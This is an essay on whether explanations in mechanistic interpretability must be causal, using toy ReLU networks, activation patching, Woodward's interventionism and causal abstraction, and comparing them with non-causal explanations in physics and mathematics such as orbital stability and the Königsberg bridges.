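# Must Explanations of Neural Networks Be Causal?

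## Two kinds of why-question about a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the insides of trained neural networks to explain what they do. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in it, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any single number is for, so researchers have to discover how the finished system works.

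Most interpretability researchers look for causes by changing something inside the network while it runs and recording what happens to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that the field "aims to understand neural networks through causal explanations". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, likewise write that to understand how networks cope with new inputs, "we must understand the causes of their behavior".

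Philosophers have described explanations that seem to cite no cause. Pointing out that a law, a structure or a piece of mathematics left no alternative to a fact seems to explain it, even though nothing in the explanation made the fact happen. Neural networks are a natural place to look for such explanations because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a network is itself a mathematical object, a deterministic function whose every number researchers can inspect. Either some good explanations of networks are non-causal, or all of them turn out to be causal.

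### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the contrast. It takes one number, x, and returns one number, y:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = h1 + h2

ReLU ("rectified linear unit") leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If x is 3, then h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and y is 3. If x is −2, then h1 is 0, h2 is 2 and y is 2. Since h1 is nonzero only for positive inputs and h2 only for negative ones, together they compute the absolute value of x.

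Researchers do use toy networks like this one. A report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studies small circuits that compute the same function. Much larger systems also have the same ingredients. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the formula for one of the two main building blocks of a transformer, the design behind current language models: W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The two-unit network is that formula with one input, one output and every constant set to zero.

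The *architecture* of a network is its fixed form: its layers, their sizes and the operations that connect them. The toy has one input, two hidden units with a ReLU each, and a weighted sum at the end. The *weights* are the numbers that a network learns in training and that then stay the same for every input. The toy has four weights, each 1 or −1, and with all of them written out its formula is y = 1·ReLU(1·x) + 1·ReLU(−1·x). These weights were not learned in training, but they could have been. The *activations* are the intermediate values that the network computes, here h1 and h2, and they change with the input.

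### Why is y equal to 3?

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the *explanandum*, and whatever someone cites to explain it the *explanans*. Suppose we ask why y came out as 3 in a single run where x was 3. The explanandum is the output of that run.

Interpretability researchers would probably use *patching*. They replace an activation in one run with its value from another run, then continue the calculation and observe the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the technique with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence and overwrites some chosen activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations are involved in processing the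 landmark. Both sentences are in English and both state a location, so the experiment does not affect any part of the model that deals only with the language or the kind of statement.

*Ablation* is a blunter instrument. The researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda think the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation in general. (In the toy it does have one: it is what a unit returns when the input has the wrong sign.)

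The following example applies all this to the two-unit network, taking the patched values from the run on −2.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, no change | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x = −2, no change | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 3, patch h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 3, patch h2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| x = 3, set h1 to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 3, set h2 to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x = 3, set h2 to its average over the two runs | 3 | 1 | 4 |

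Patching h1 lowers the output from 3 to 0. Setting h2 to zero changes nothing, because h2 was already zero. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual measure of such results, the *indirect effect*, which is the output when the component keeps its natural value minus the output when the researcher substitutes another value. For patching h1, that is 3 − 0 = 3. So the output was 3 because h1 was 3, h1 was 3 because x was 3, and h2 added nothing.

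The table also shows that the substitute value matters. Barez and colleagues call a set of components causally necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if the set reproduces the behaviour on its own. With zeros as substitutes, h1 is both necessary and sufficient, because the output falls to 0 without h1 and stays at 3 without h2. But if the researcher replaces h2's value with the one from the other run, the output is 5, so h1 is no longer sufficient. No input could produce that combination of values, since x would have to be positive and negative at once. The answer still stands, but it is relative to a comparison. It explains, roughly, why the output is 3 rather than what the network would have given with a particular substitute value.

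### Why is y never negative?

Now change the explanandum. Try any input whatever, and y comes out as zero or more. Why?

The explanation takes three steps. ReLU never returns a negative number, whatever goes into it, so h1 and h2 are never negative. The output weights are both positive, so multiplying by them keeps the sign. And a sum of numbers that are zero or more is itself zero or more. (The zero constants matter too: subtract 10 at the end and the claim is false.)

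The fact being explained here is about all possible runs. The explanation includes no activations, only things that are the same in every run: the form of ReLU, which is part of the architecture, and the output weights and constants, which are fixed after training. Even the two weights that carry x to the hidden units don't matter. If we changed them from 1 and −1 to 7 and 40, the network would no longer compute the absolute value of x, but its output would still never be negative, for the same reason.

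Patching seems unable to explain why y is never negative. Every patched value in the table came out of a ReLU in some run, so every patched output is zero or more, and the same will be true of further patches, leaving no contrast to observe. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, more generally, patching results support claims only about the model's behaviour on the prompts the researcher chose. Running the network on a million inputs and finding no negative output would be excellent evidence that y is never negative, but it would not explain why.

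An experimenter can also set h1 to −10 by hand, a value that no ordinary run produces. When x is 3, this gives y = −10, so the sign of y does depend on the signs of the hidden values. We still need to explain why the hidden values are never negative in an ordinary run, and the explanation is the form of ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. The experimenter could also change the weights. If the output weight on h2 is changed from 1 to −1, an input of −2 gives an output of −2. People disagree about whether this sort of experiment makes the explanation causal.

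Questions with a "never" in them also matter beyond small networks. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic methods most necessary for tasks that include verifying that a model lacks some capability and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs anyone has tested. Both require showing that something will not happen on any input.

### What "mechanistic" means

The name "mechanistic interpretability" doesn't settle which answers count, because researchers use it in several ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four in *Mechanistic?*. In the two cultural senses, the term means either whatever a particular community of researchers produces or all research on interpreting AI models. The other two senses are technical, and they differ on whether an explanation must be causal.

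In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic when it explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of the values computed between input and output. Saphra and Wiegreffe say explicitly that this sense requires causal methods. It excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs, and work that only describes how a network's internal representations are arranged. Some researchers would narrow it further by requiring a complete causal pathway from input to output. In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals, "including its activations or weights", is mechanistic.

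The explanation of why y is 3 is mechanistic in both senses. The explanation of why y is never negative is clearly mechanistic in the broad sense, since it describes weights and operations, but less clearly in the narrow sense. One can reach it without an intervention, which suggests that it isn't causal. But Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a causal mechanism as a function that transforms causes into effects, and ReLU is such a function. So an explanation that relies on the form of ReLU might be about a causal mechanism even if it mentions no particular cause.

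The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" doesn't settle the matter either. Chris Olah coined it, and he and his colleagues first used it publicly in a 2020 article, for the project of understanding neurons "in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that by 2024 research under the label rarely referred to causality. Recent surveys give causality a larger role. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim as finding components whose activations are "causally responsible for specific behaviors", a phrase that doesn't obviously cover things that never vary. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals, which for them include the learned weights, and to establish cause and effect through interventions such as patching and ablation. The account of why y is never negative meets the first requirement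 but, as it stands, not the second. Yet the definition of the field that they give later requires only an account of how a model computes its output, through its activations and the parameters that produce them.

### Determination

*Determination* is a neutral term for the general relation in which one fact fixes another. Causation is one kind of determination, as when a spark sets off a fire and so fixes the fact that there will be a fire. Other candidates are mathematical necessitation, in which some facts fix another as a matter of mathematics, and grounding, the non-causal relation in which a fact holds in virtue of more basic facts. An *explanation by determination*, as the term is used here, shows what fixed a fact when the fixing relation is not causal. Together, the form of ReLU, the positive output weights and the zero constants certainly fix the fact that y is never negative, but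 people dispute what follows from that.

A sceptic may deny that the account explains anything, on the grounds that it proves that y is never negative, and a proof gives a reason to believe a fact without giving the reason why it is so. A defender can reply that, for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a scientific explanation answers a why-question and shows that the phenomenon was to be expected, which the account seems to do. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term *mechanistic* interpretability for explanations that trace a causal process step by step, and they contrast these with explanations that appeal to general laws or principles. They are defining a field, and they add that work outside it can still be useful. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise grant that explanations "come in many flavours", some of which invoke natural laws,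 before they identify the field with the search for causal mechanisms. In neuroscience, *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) presents topological explanation, which cites the layout of a network of connections, alongside causal explanation, partly because causal chains in a system as complex as a brain may be hard to observe or even define.

If the account does explain, it might still be an implicitly causal explanation. The weights and the ReLUs help produce y on every run, and the output could have been negative had the weights been different. That is a promising start on the philosopher James Woodward's view, which ties causal explanation to what would happen under interventions. However, none of the three steps mentions a process or an event, and the reasoning would hold for the function even if nobody ever ran the network.

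Whether causal methods could have *found* the account is a separate question, though people easily confuse it with the last one. An experiment can lead a researcher to a mathematical fact, and reading the weights can reveal a causal mechanism. Anyone who reads the toy's four weights can predict every row of the table without running anything. Reading the weights was once a practical way to study real networks. Mueller and colleagues recall that in 1986 Rumelhart and his co-authors inspected each activation and weight in their trained networks, and that researchers began experimenting on the internals only decades later, when networks had grown far too large to read this way.

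## The case that explanations of models must be causal

Networks have grown too large to read, which is a practical reason to experiment on them. Some researchers and philosophers hold a stronger view that would apply even if every network were small. They think that explaining why a network does something means saying what its behaviour depends on, and therefore what would happen if something inside the network changed. On this view, a claim without that information doesn't explain the behaviour, even if it has been proved true.

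### Correlation and intervention

Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the two-unit network, h3 = ReLU(x), which computes the same function as h1 but has an output weight of zero, so that y = h1 + h2 + 0·h3. On every positive input, h3 equals y, so someone who only recorded activations would find h3 as good a predictor of the output as h1. Yet h3 has nothing to do with why y is 3 when x is 3. Setting h3 to zero leaves y at 3, whereas setting h1 to zero reduces y to 0.

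The philosopher James Woodward built a general account of explanation on this difference in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Some earlier philosophers had tied causes to what a free agent could bring about, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons to think free action an inadequate basis for a theory of causation. Woodward relies instead on the notion of an *intervention*, which can be any process at all, human or natural, as long as it changes things in the right way. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. An intervention on X must meet four conditions:

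- It causes X to take some value.
- It takes control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- It is independent of any other cause of Y that works by a route bypassing X.

X is then a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances.

Writing a zero into h3 meets all four conditions. The zero replaces whatever ReLU(x) would have returned, it can affect y only through h3, and the choice of zero doesn't depend on h1 or h2. Changing x from 3 to 5 doesn't meet them. It changes both h3 and y, but x also affects y through h1, so we can't tell whether h3 contributed to the change in y. A researcher therefore can't find out what h3 does just by running the network on more inputs.

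In most sciences these conditions are hard to meet. A drug may work partly through the patient's expectations, which is why doctors need placebos. The conditions are very easy to meet in a neural network because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can intervene at any point and as precisely as they like.

Woodward holds that an explanation must answer *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, meaning it must show how what it explains would have changed if the facts it cites had been different. "y is 3 because h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and y is their sum" meets this requirement, because by the same equation y would have been 1 if h1 had been 1. Many valid derivations don't meet it. We can derive h1 = 3 from y = 3 and h2 = 0, but nobody would explain h1 by citing the output. If we overwrite y with 10, h1 is still 3.

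The equation in an explanation must also keep holding, at least over some range, when we intervene on its variables. Woodward calls this *invariance*, and it comes in degrees. The equation y = h1 + h2 holds whatever values we write into the two units. By contrast, at least one of h1 and h2 is zero on every input, but a single patch can break this regularity. When x is 3, writing 2 into h2 leaves h1 at 3, so neither is zero. Woodward's standard therefore differs from the traditional demand for a law of nature. A relation can be invariant even if it breaks down under some changes, as y = h1 + h2 does if we change the output weights, and it can hold without exception on every input and still not be invariant.

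The explanation of why y is never negative fits this view, even though it was a derivation and mentioned no intervention. It meets Woodward's test, applied to weights instead of activations, because it included the output weights, which could make y negative if we changed them, and left out the weights on x, which could not.

A derivation can be valid without doing any of this sorting. One could also prove that y is never negative by first showing that y is the absolute value of x. That proof uses the exact values of all four weights, although y would stay nonnegative under many changes to them. So a defender of the causal view can say that the account explains only because it picks out what makes a difference. It remains open whether changing a weight counts as the right sort of intervention, and Woodward himself allows that some explanations answer what-if questions without describing the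 effects of any intervention.

### Circuits, heads and features

Interpretability researchers write that a *circuit* (a small part of a network that carries out some task) computes a function, or that an *attention head* (a component that moves information between positions in a text) mediates a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that these are claims about causal influence within the model, even if the researchers don't realise it. They think that anyone who sets out to reverse engineer a network's computations is committed to making causal claims.

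They sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, and illustrate it with refusal, when a language model declines a request. On the bottom rung, a researcher finds that activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. The researcher can then decode refusal from that layer, but can't conclude that the layer computes it, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

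On the middle rung, the researcher replaces the layer's activations with chosen values and finds that the rate of refusal changes. This shows that the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but the result may not carry over to a new *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards. On the top rung, the researcher takes a single prompt that jailbroke the model and asks what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The earlier experiment doesn't answer this question, because evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next.

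Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often claim more than the rung of their evidence allows. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, re-describes a network's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method shows only that this re-description fits the data, so it doesn't establish that the features are the network's own concepts. Having another model describe each feature is of limited help, since such descriptions can score well even on random structure. Circuit discovery by ablation produces evidence from the middle rung, but it doesn't establish that the circuit it finds is the only one that fits.

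Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations, is highly accurate, but pushing the activations in the direction it found does not reliably change the model's behaviour. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near them.

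For claims about which component is responsible for which behaviour, the argument seems to me as good as settled by examples like h3.

One of the paper's section headings, "Interpretability Questions Are Causal Questions", makes a stronger claim, which the paper's examples support less well. For the question "why is y never negative?", the bottom rung of the ladder tells us that no observed run gave a negative output, and the middle rung tells us that setting x to any value still gives none. Both restate the fact that needs explaining.

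### Causal models at two levels

Researchers can know that an activation affects a network's output without knowing what algorithm the network runs. They would like to say, for example, that a network compares two shapes, then compares two more, and then compares the results. What would make such a description true of a network that computes by multiplying many numbers?

On one view, a network implements an algorithm when the network's states correspond to the algorithm's steps. Critics replied that if any correspondence will do, the claim is trivial, because one can be found between almost any complicated system and almost any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take up a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers, who required the correspondence to preserve causal relations. This makes causation part of the explanation's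 content as well as a way of testing it. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume an interventionist view of explanation without defending it, and they acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation.

A *causal model*, in their sense, is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. An input variable depends on no other variable, so its function returns a constant, and we change the input by changing that constant. To run the model, we start from the inputs and work forward until every variable has a value. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function, most simply with a constant. The two-unit network is already a causal model with variables x, h1, h2 and y, and ablating h1 is an intervention on it.

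Now take a detailed causal model L and a simpler one H. We need a translation τ (tau), which turns the values of L's variables into values for H's, and a translation ω (omega), which turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the following must hold:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model L, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model H and run that. If the two results always agree, H is a *causal abstraction* of L. The kind that matters most here is a *constructive* abstraction, in which each variable in H corresponds to its own group of variables in L, and some variables in L may have no counterpart in H.

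### A worked example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task called hierarchical equality. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. The simple model H has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of them 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and C is 1 if B1 equals B2; each is 0 otherwise. H therefore consists of three XNOR gates, which return 1 when their two inputs are equal.

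The detailed model L is a neural network with inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each and an output z. The first hidden layer is:

- p1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and p2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- p3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and p4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The sum p1 + p2 is the absolute difference between x1 and x2, by the same trick as in the two-unit network. Call it d1, and call p3 + p4 d2. The second hidden layer and the output are:

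- q1 = ReLU(d1 − d2) and q2 = ReLU(d2 − d1)
- q3 = d1 and q4 = d2
- z = ReLU(q1 + q2 − 0.99·q3 − 0.99·q4)

If exactly one pair is mismatched, z is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both pairs are matched or both are mismatched, z is 0. (The minus signs are essential. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and the network would get the answer wrong.)

To translate L into H, let B1 be 1 when p1 equals p2, let B2 be 1 when p3 equals p4, and let C be 1 when z is zero or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in H. We can test the correspondence by patching, which the literature on causal abstraction calls an *interchange intervention*. With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base input and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source input, we replace the base values of p1 and p2 with those from the source.

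| Run | p1, p2 | p3, p4 | q1, q2, q3, q4 | z | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with p1, p2 from source | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, d1 and d2 are both 1, so the sum inside the final ReLU is −1.98 and z is 0, which translates to C = 1. For the other side of the equation, we run H on the base input with B1 set to 0, its value in the source run. B2 is also 0, so C is 1 and the two sides agree. Both ordinary runs gave C = 0, so the patch can't have produced C = 1 by copying the source's answer.

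One agreement proves little, but here we can check every other case too. Whatever values a patch brings in, d1 and d2 are each 0 or 1, so there are only four combinations, and the network gives the right output for each. This example is slightly awkward for the causal view, because a few lines of arithmetic establish what would happen under thousands of interventions that nobody has carried out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a larger handmade network for the same task, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1, for which a computer checked the match.

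For Geiger and colleagues, a state *represents* a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. In the last row of the table, the patch makes p1 and p2 indicate a mismatched first pair when the pair actually matches, and the network wrongly answers that the pairs are alike. So by these criteria, even the claim that p1 and p2 represent a mismatch, which sounds like a description, depends on what happens when we intervene.

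### Networks that nobody designed

Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. The experimenters could find no groups of neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2. They then rotated the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing them in new coordinates that each mix several neurons, and the XNOR model fitted. *Causal Abstraction* reports that looking at the weights of such a network gives no insight into whether it runs the algorithm. This strongly supports experimenting on networks, but it concerns how to find an explanation more than what makes something an explanation.

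With language models, researchers usually settle for an approximate match between the network and the simple model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that an approximate abstraction can still be faithful enough for genuine explanation. Researchers usually measure the match by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of patches after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *PLOT* (2026) warns that a high score supports the correspondence on the pairs of inputs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls causal abstraction necessary for a valid interpretation, which comes very close to saying that explanations of networks must be causal, but it also calls for other theoretical frameworks alongside causal abstraction.

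*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) applies the method to real language models to study how they keep track of which things go together. For example, a model reads who loves which food and must then say who loves pie. Earlier researchers had found evidence that models look up the answer by its position in the list. But with seven groups in the list, position alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly. The paper therefore examines two alternatives alongside the positional mechanism. In one, the model searches for the food named in the question, and in the other it carries a pointer directly to the person.

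All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so researchers need an interchange intervention to tell them apart. In an invented example, the original prompt lists Ann with pie, Bob with jam, Joe with tea and Max with figs, and asks who loves figs. A second prompt lists Tim with jam, Joe with pie and Sue with tea, and asks who loves pie. The researcher takes the model's internal state at the last word of the second prompt and patches it into the run on the original. If the state carries a position, the answer should be Bob, who is second in the original list. If it carries the food, the answer should be Ann, and if it points to the person, Joe. If the patch does nothing, the model will still answer Max.

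The researchers tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks of this kind, and two did all ten. The researchers patched the whole state at the last word, at different layers, and observed from the answers how the three mechanisms interacted. As the title suggests, the models don't rely on a single mechanism. Researchers probably could not have reached that conclusion about these models without intervening.

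### A definition that excludes other explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation is valid as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four requirements: it must be *model-level*, *ontic*, *causal-mechanistic* and *falsifiable*.

A model-level explanation accounts for the output probabilities of the neural network alone. Explaining a whole product built on a language model is a different task, because most such products add other software, such as search tools or a procedure for choosing among possible words. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to idealisations that merely help someone predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation shows step by step, without gaps, how the components interact. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

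Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with three other kinds. In a *statistical* explanation, X explains Y whenever X changes the probability of Y, that is, whenever P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y). The idle unit h3 would meet this condition. A *telic* explanation cites a purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. A *nomological* explanation cites general laws or principles. Their example is a linguist who explains the structure of human languages by laws of universal grammar. The account of why y is never negative is probably nomological, if it belongs anywhere on the list, since it relies on a general truth about ReLU and doesn't trace any particular run.

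One reason to be so strict is that an explanation can match all of a network's outputs and still be false. A program that squares x and takes the positive square root gives the same output as the two-unit network on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this program *behaviourally* faithful but not *explanatorily* faithful, because explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, and the network never computes x².

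This is a good reason to reject explanations that ignore the inside of a network. It doesn't count against the account of why y is never negative, because that account correctly describes the network's actual weights and operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the causal-mechanistic requirement itself mainly on the grounds that active researchers in the field seek explanations of this kind. This is true, but it doesn't show that there are no other kinds to find.

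### Does the field meet its own standard?

Stein's *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* uses case studies to argue that central examples of the field's work do not. A mechanistic explanation breaks a system into parts, identifies what each part does and shows how the parts together cause the behaviour. Several philosophers have argued that some systems are too complexly structured to be broken up in this way, and neural networks appear to be such systems. If they can't be decomposed, the field isn't providing mechanistic explanations, and Stein argues that the empirical evidence is against decomposition.

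The best reply is that a system's parts needn't be the units its designers named. Decomposing the rotated network into neurons failed, and an observer who stopped there would have sided with Stein. But when the experimenters changed coordinates, they found parts that behaved as the XNOR model required. *Causal Abstraction* treats any proposed division of a network as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. On that view, failure with one set of parts doesn't show that there are none, and complexity is a reason to look for better ones.

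Geiger and colleagues concede that after such a translation, intervening on a "part" may mean replacing whole functions in the network instead of changing the activations of a few neurons. The more freely we can redraw the parts, the less it means to find them. Success on the hierarchical equality task is also weak evidence about a language model with billions of weights.

Even if Stein is right, the objection applies mainly to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which requires a complete chain through the components. Woodward requires less. When an intervention reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, we learn something about what refusal depends on, even if nobody can say which parts of the network do what.

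## Explanations in physics that cite no cause

In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward discusses a derivation from physics that uses the number of dimensions of space to explain why planets can have stable orbits. His account of causal explanation doesn't cover it. *The Limits of Causal Explanation* (2008), a short commentary on the book, quotes his verdict that it "seems implausible" to read the derivation as about "interventions on the dimensionality of space-time".

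### Orbits in d dimensions

Geometry suggests why Newton's gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the sun's pull spreads out evenly in every direction, then at distance r it is spread over a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength at any one point falls as 1/r². This assumes that the total over every such sphere is the same, which is a form of *Gauss's law*. Callender (2005) explains in *Answers in search of a question* that the surface of a sphere in d dimensions grows as r^(d−1). If Gauss's law still holds there, the force is k/r^(d−1), where k is a constant, so gravity in four dimensions would follow an inverse cube law.

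A planet on a circular orbit needs an inward pull of exactly the right size. With less it moves away, and with more it falls in. Let m be the planet's mass and M its angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the sun that stays constant as long as every force on the planet points along the line to the sun. The pull it needs at distance r is then M²/(mr³). On a circular orbit of radius R, gravity supplies exactly this amount, which we can call F₀:

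k/R^(d−1) = M²/(mR³) = F₀

Now suppose something nudges the planet straight outwards by a small fraction ε of the radius, so that r = R(1 + ε). For small ε, (1 + ε)^(−n) is about 1 − nε, which gives:

- pull supplied: F₀(1 − (d − 1)ε)
- pull needed: F₀(1 − 3ε)
- supplied minus needed: F₀(4 − d)ε

In three dimensions the difference is positive. If the planet moves out by 1%, gravity weakens by about 2%, but the pull needed to keep it in a circular orbit falls by about 3%, so gravity draws it back. In five dimensions gravity weakens by about 4%, so the planet keeps moving outward. An inward nudge makes ε negative, so the planet moves back out in three dimensions but falls into the sun in five. In four dimensions the two pulls are equal at every distance, so a nudged planet keeps drifting. Circular orbits are therefore stable only if d is below 4.

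Real orbits aren't circles, but Callender gives a proof by the physicist W. Büchel that covers ellipses too. Let r₁ be the planet's smallest distance from the sun and r₂ its largest. At r₁ gravity must be weaker than a circular orbit would need, or the planet would carry on inwards, and at r₂ it must be stronger. For d above 2, combining these conditions with the conservation of energy gives:

(M²/mr₁²)(1/2 − 1/(d − 2)) < (M²/mr₂²)(1/2 − 1/(d − 2))

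Since r₁ is smaller than r₂, the first factor is larger on the left. The inequality can therefore hold only if the second factor is negative, which again requires d to be below 4.

Callender doubts that this shows much about the actual solar system. Büchel counts an orbit as stable only if it stays within its bounds forever, but no planet has been orbiting for more than 15 billion years, and some orbits in higher dimensions might last that long. The result also doesn't single out three dimensions, because bounded orbits exist in two as well, although the physicist Paul Ehrenfest found that they don't close up on themselves.

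The derivation also assumes that Gauss's law holds in any number of dimensions. Callender points out that an inverse square force could operate in thirteen dimensions. A planet drawn towards a single centre moves in a plane, however many dimensions the space has, so its orbits under that force would be as stable as in three dimensions. The number of dimensions matters to the orbits only because it affects the force law.

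This makes it hard to say what an intervention on the number of dimensions would be. An intervention has to affect the orbits only through the dimensions, but adding two dimensions to space would presumably also do something to the planet and the sun, which are three-dimensional objects. We would also have to decide what stays fixed. If Gauss's law does, the orbits become unstable, and if the inverse square law does, they don't change. Callender mentions a speculation that the number of dimensions has changed over time, and if that is right Woodward's verdict might need revising. Otherwise it seems correct. (Physicists have often run the argument backwards, taking stable orbits to explain why space has three dimensions, and this problem of reversal affects non-causal explanations generally.)

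### The bridges of Königsberg

In 1736 seven bridges connected the four land masses of Königsberg, and nobody had managed a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler explained why. Each time a walker passes through a land mass, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. Every land mass except the start and finish of the walk must therefore have an even number of bridges, so at most two can have an odd number. In Königsberg one island had five bridges and the other three land masses had three each. Since all four had an odd number, no such walk was possible.

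The full theorem adds the converse. If the bridges connect all the land masses, and either none or exactly two of these have an odd number of bridges, then a suitable walk exists. (Exactly one is impossible, because every bridge has two ends and so the numbers must add up to an even total.)

Intervening on Königsberg's bridges is physically possible. If the town had built an eighth bridge between the two riverbanks, each bank would have had four, and a walker could have crossed all eight exactly once by starting on one island and finishing on the other. *The Limits of Causal Explanation* objects that changing the bridges would replace one bridge system with another instead of altering the original. That would be right if the layout defined the thing we were asking about, but we were asking about Königsberg, which would still be the same town if it gained or lost a bridge.

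### Two reasons for calling an explanation non-causal

Philosophers often cite both examples as non-causal explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a different reason for each, drawing on Woodward's later work. In the orbit case, nobody can intervene on the fact that does the explaining. In the Königsberg case people can, but the link between that fact and the outcome is mathematical, so no change in the laws of nature would let anyone complete the walk over the original seven bridges.

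One can accept one reason and reject the other. Gauss's law and Newton's laws of motion link the number of dimensions to orbits, and these laws could have been false. So if somebody found a way to change the number of dimensions, the explanation of stable orbits would look causal. Euler's explanation already allows for interventions, so anyone who calls it non-causal must think that a mathematical link can't be a causal one. This is not obvious, since if a walk becomes possible after a town builds a bridge, it is natural to say that the builders made the walk possible.

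Whether a link counts as mathematical also depends on which facts are included in the question and which are left to the answer. Saatsi (2018), in *A Pluralist Account of Non-Causal Explanations in Science and Mathematics*, asks why two one-kilogram objects have a combined mass of two kilograms, given that masses add. The answer, 1 + 1 = 2, is pure mathematics only because the question already contains all the physics. The answer about the orbits would also be pure mathematics if we asked why they are stable in three dimensions, given Gauss's law and the laws of motion.

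### Laws that constrain other laws

Physicists derive some of their most general laws from symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics as they were. Take two particles at positions x₁ and x₂ on a line, and let V be their potential energy, which depends only on their positions. If the laws are the same everywhere, moving both particles by the same amount leaves V unchanged, so V depends only on the separation x₁ − x₂. The force on each particle is minus the rate at which V changes as that particle moves, so the two forces are equal and opposite. Since force is the rate of change of momentum, the total momentum never changes.

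Energy conservation follows in a similar way if the laws are the same at all times. If gravity were weaker on Tuesdays, we could lift a weight on Tuesday, lower it on Wednesday and get back more energy than we had used. Nobody can intervene on a symmetry of the laws, just as nobody can intervene on the number of dimensions. Shi points out in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?* that we can also derive the symmetry from the conservation law, so the derivation doesn't establish which one explains the other.

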